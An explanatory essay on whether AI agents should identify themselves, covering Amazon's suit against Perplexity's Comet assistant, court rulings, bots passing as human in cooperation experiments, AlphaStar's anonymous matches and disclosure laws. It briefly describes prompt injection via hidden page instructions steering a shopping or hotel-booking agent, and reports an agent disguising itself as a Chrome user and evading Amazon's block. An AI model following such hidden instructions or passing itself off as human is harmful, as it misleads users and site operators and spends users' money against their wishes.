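In August 2025 Amazon asked Perplexity to make its Comet assistant identify itself. According to *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, Perplexity refused and Amazon then blocked Comet. Within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version that got around the block. Amazon sued in November.

#### What each side wants from identification

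The dispute over identification concerns the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends to every website to identify what kind of browser it is. Amazon alleges that Comet's string named Google Chrome, so the assistant looked like a human customer using Chrome. Amazon's rules require agents to identify themselves, and the company says it needs to know about them to protect customers' accounts. For instance, someone could hide instructions in a product page that make an assistant buy the wrong thing.

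Perplexity responds in its appeal brief that Comet uses substantially the same user-agent string as Microsoft Edge, Opera and other browsers built on the same software, and that no law requires it to use a different one (PPC Land, 2026). Browsers have long imitated each other in this way. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* points out that Chrome's string also contains "Mozilla" and "Safari", because websites often withhold features from browsers they don't recognise.

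Perplexity also argues that Amazon wants the assistant to identify itself so that Amazon can block it and make customers look at advertisements. Amazon earned $17.7 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2025, and an assistant can skip the sponsored products. Amazon has complained internally that its advertisers don't pay to have their ads shown to "automated agents". Perplexity argued in a blog post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025) that companies have no right to discriminate against users because of the AI they choose.

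A shop that knows an agent is visiting can watch for fraud, but it can also refuse service or show the agent a different page. *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* gives the example of a hotel website with a hidden message telling a visiting assistant that its user has changed their mind and wants a suite instead of the cheapest room. The message could work even if the assistant didn't identify itself, since people wouldn't see it, but a site that can pick out agents could show it only to them, with less risk of discovery.

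Amazon compares shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's wish not to take part. But according to Perplexity's brief, Amazon's own "Buy for Me" tool buys goods from other retailers' websites, often without the retailer's knowledge, and has listed Perplexity's merchandise.

#### What the courts decided

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law that forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. On 9 March 2026 district judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken it. Jones Day (2026) reports that she ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected. She said at the hearing that people ought to be able to use such assistants, but that she was "kind of stuck" with a very broad law. The appeals court suspended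 her order while it considered the case.

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit overturned the order. It reasoned that the law punishes the person who accesses a computer, and that because the assistant is a tool, that person is the customer using it to access Amazon's computers. The claim under California's similar law failed for the same reason. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) adds that the judges worried about exposing ordinary users to criminal charges.

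The court ruled only on access under these hacking laws, on the evidence then before it, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in some other way. In a footnote, it said that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms its users agree to. This could shift the legal risk from the company that makes the agent to the customer who uses it. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on the ruling alongside McCarthy, worries that people could break such terms unintentionally unless they check the rules of every site they visit. But he also sees Amazon's side, because the company had made its wishes perfectly clear.

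Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider its August ruling, but on 10 September the court left it in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint, which relies on contract law instead of hacking law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. The August ruling decided only that Amazon could not have its order against Perplexity while the case continues.

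The ruling also does not require Amazon to let agents in. On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's conditions. Amazon again objected that the agent did not identify itself, and said that it seemed to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

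PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* reports that Amazon has blocked dozens of outside agents, including ChatGPT, while Walmart and Target are testing ways to work with them. Amazon has its own shopping assistant and a very large advertising business to protect. A smaller shop that needs customers may welcome agents that bring them.

### What a bot gains by passing as a person

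Perplexity had a commercial reason not to label its assistant, since a label would have made the assistant easy to block. Even when nobody can block a bot, it may do better without a label because people cooperate with it more.

The best-known test is by Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*. Almost 700 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with either a person or a bot. The researchers told some participants the truth about their partner and others the opposite, which produced four combinations:

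- a person presented as a person;
- a person presented as a bot;
- a bot presented as a person;
- a bot presented as a bot.

Bots that participants took for people drew more cooperation than real people did, but this advantage disappeared when participants knew that their partner was a bot.

The bots probably did well because they were consistent. *Cooperating with Machines* (2018), co-written by Jacob Crandall, one of the researchers, found that a learning algorithm for repeated games tended to keep cooperating once both sides had begun, while people more often broke off a profitable arrangement for a quick gain. Participants who thought their steady partner was human had good reason to keep cooperating, but those who thought it was a bot started out with less goodwill. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that this bias persisted even as the bot kept showing that it was willing to cooperate.

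Jiang and colleagues found that people gradually learn to prefer generous bots, which seems to conflict with this result, but their selectors saw after every round what the candidate they had rejected would have returned. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects doesn't find out how well steady cooperation would have gone. Her defection may also lead the bot to defect, which seems to justify her distrust. The gap between the labels over a whole game therefore also reflects the bot's reactions.

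How much a bot loses from disclosure also depends on the bot. Participants in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment cooperated often with GPT-5.2 even though they all knew what it was, perhaps because it could explain its strategy. Wang and colleagues' fair agents also avoided the loss. The 2019 result shows that disclosure can cancel a bot's advantage, but a designer may be able to recover some of it.

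### AlphaStar's anonymous matches

Researchers who want to know how good a program is face a related problem, because opponents who recognise it may stop playing normally. In July 2019, Blizzard announced that DeepMind's program AlphaStar would play on the European ladder of StarCraft II, the ranking system in which the strategy game matches players of similar strength. Players could opt in to meeting it, but nobody told them which of their matches were against it. (Meta likewise hid Cicero's identity from its Diplomacy opponents.)

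The companies said anonymity would keep the matches as close as possible to ordinary ones. Players who knew they were facing AlphaStar might try strange tactics that they would never risk against a person, or study recordings of its earlier games. AlphaStar's rating would then no longer be comparable with a human player's. *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that the final version ranked above 99.8% of active players.

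That figure is a fair measure of how AlphaStar did against people playing their usual game, but not of how it would have done against people trying to beat AlphaStar in particular. An exhibition match that January suggests the results might have differed. AlphaStar had won all ten of its earlier games against two professionals, but then one of them, Grzegorz Komincz, beat it live. He kept raiding its base with a few units carried by air, and the program repeatedly turned its whole army round to chase them. This is weak evidence, because it was only one game and he was facing a new version with a more restricted view of the map. Still, a player who knew he was facing the same program again could have reused the trick.

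DeepMind did try to find such weaknesses during training. It trained some programs, called exploiters, solely to beat the main ones, which then had to learn to counter them. Tseng and colleagues later tried similar rounds of attack and defence with KataGo, but the defended program still lost to newly trained attackers. DeepMind could have checked whether AlphaStar had similar gaps by running a second ladder trial under the program's own name and comparing the two ratings over time. The difference would have combined the effect of the label with the effect of opponents studying the program, and a firm would want to know that combined effect before releasing an agent openly.

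### What the law requires

Researchers could hide AlphaStar and Cicero partly because few laws then required a machine to identify itself. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required any company that provides an AI system meant to interact directly with people to design it so that they learn they are dealing with an AI, no later than the start of the interaction. Companies that ignore this requirement risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

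The company doesn't have to tell people they are dealing with a machine if that would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the same situation. Certain systems that the police and other authorities use against crime are also exempt from this requirement. The Act doesn't apply at all to systems developed solely for scientific research, an exemption that might cover an experiment like Cicero's.

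Article 50 would not settle many of the disputes described so far. It protects human beings, so it doesn't require a shopping agent to identify itself to Amazon's servers or to another company's negotiating agent. The Act's definition of AI also leaves out simple programs that only follow rules written by people, so it probably excludes Timber Hill's pricing program, whose exploitation Norway's Supreme Court declined to punish. An AI disclosure notice also needn't reveal whose interests the AI serves or how it will behave, which may matter more to an opponent than the fact that it is a machine.

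California's bot law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot online to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity, but only if the aim is to deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that the account is a bot avoids liability. A sales bot that poses as a person but describes its product honestly may not break this law, and the law does not cover a bot that only collects gold in a game, because it isn't used to encourage a sale or influence a vote. The law does not require large websites to look for bots.

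A second Californian law, in force since January 2026, covers only chatbots designed to keep people company. Their operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. This requirement applies even when no sale or vote is involved.

### Who gains and who pays when a machine is labelled

People have a strong claim to know when they are dealing with a machine, because they can't agree to an exchange with a machine they mistake for a person. They may confide in it, or give up money because they think a person needs it. Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist of technology at Oxford, told Nature Middle East (2019) that he hoped for "a right to know in most situations", or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. He also thought a drive for efficiency could make people overlook the social benefits of dealing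 with another person.

Labels can also benefit people materially, as in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, where selectors made better choices when they could see who was a bot.

The case against compulsory labels is strongest where cooperation benefits everyone. If a label turned mutual cooperation into mutual defection in Anwar and Georgalos's game, the person and the machine's owner would each lose 13 of their 30 points a round. A bot that coordinates traffic or helps people share a scarce resource might do more good if nobody knew it was a bot. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human-machine interactions* (2019), a press release about the experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, argues that society will have to decide where transparency matters more than efficiency.

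The argument from efficiency is much weaker in bargaining over a fixed sum. In Godazgar and colleagues' experiment, the label mainly moved money from labelled players to the others. An owner whose agent earns less under its true label loses money, but mostly to the other bargainers, and it is hard to see why the label should be hidden from them to prevent that.

Developers can sometimes tell the organiser that a player is a machine without telling its opponents. Blizzard knew which accounts belonged to AlphaStar, so it could have stepped in if something had gone wrong, while the players treated the program like anyone else. This doesn't help a player who objects to facing a machine unknowingly, though asking people to opt in beforehand partly meets that objection. It also requires an organiser with no stake in the outcome. Amazon both runs the shop and is the other party to the sale, so an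 agent that identifies itself to the organiser also identifies itself to its opponent.

Compulsory labels also depend on detection. If only honest owners label their machines, they bear the whole machine penalty, while disguised bots still receive the goodwill meant for people. Better detection reduces that advantage, but it again raises the risk of false accusations. A person whom a classifier wrongly labels as a bot could expect to be treated much like the human players whom Godazgar and colleagues presented as "AI".
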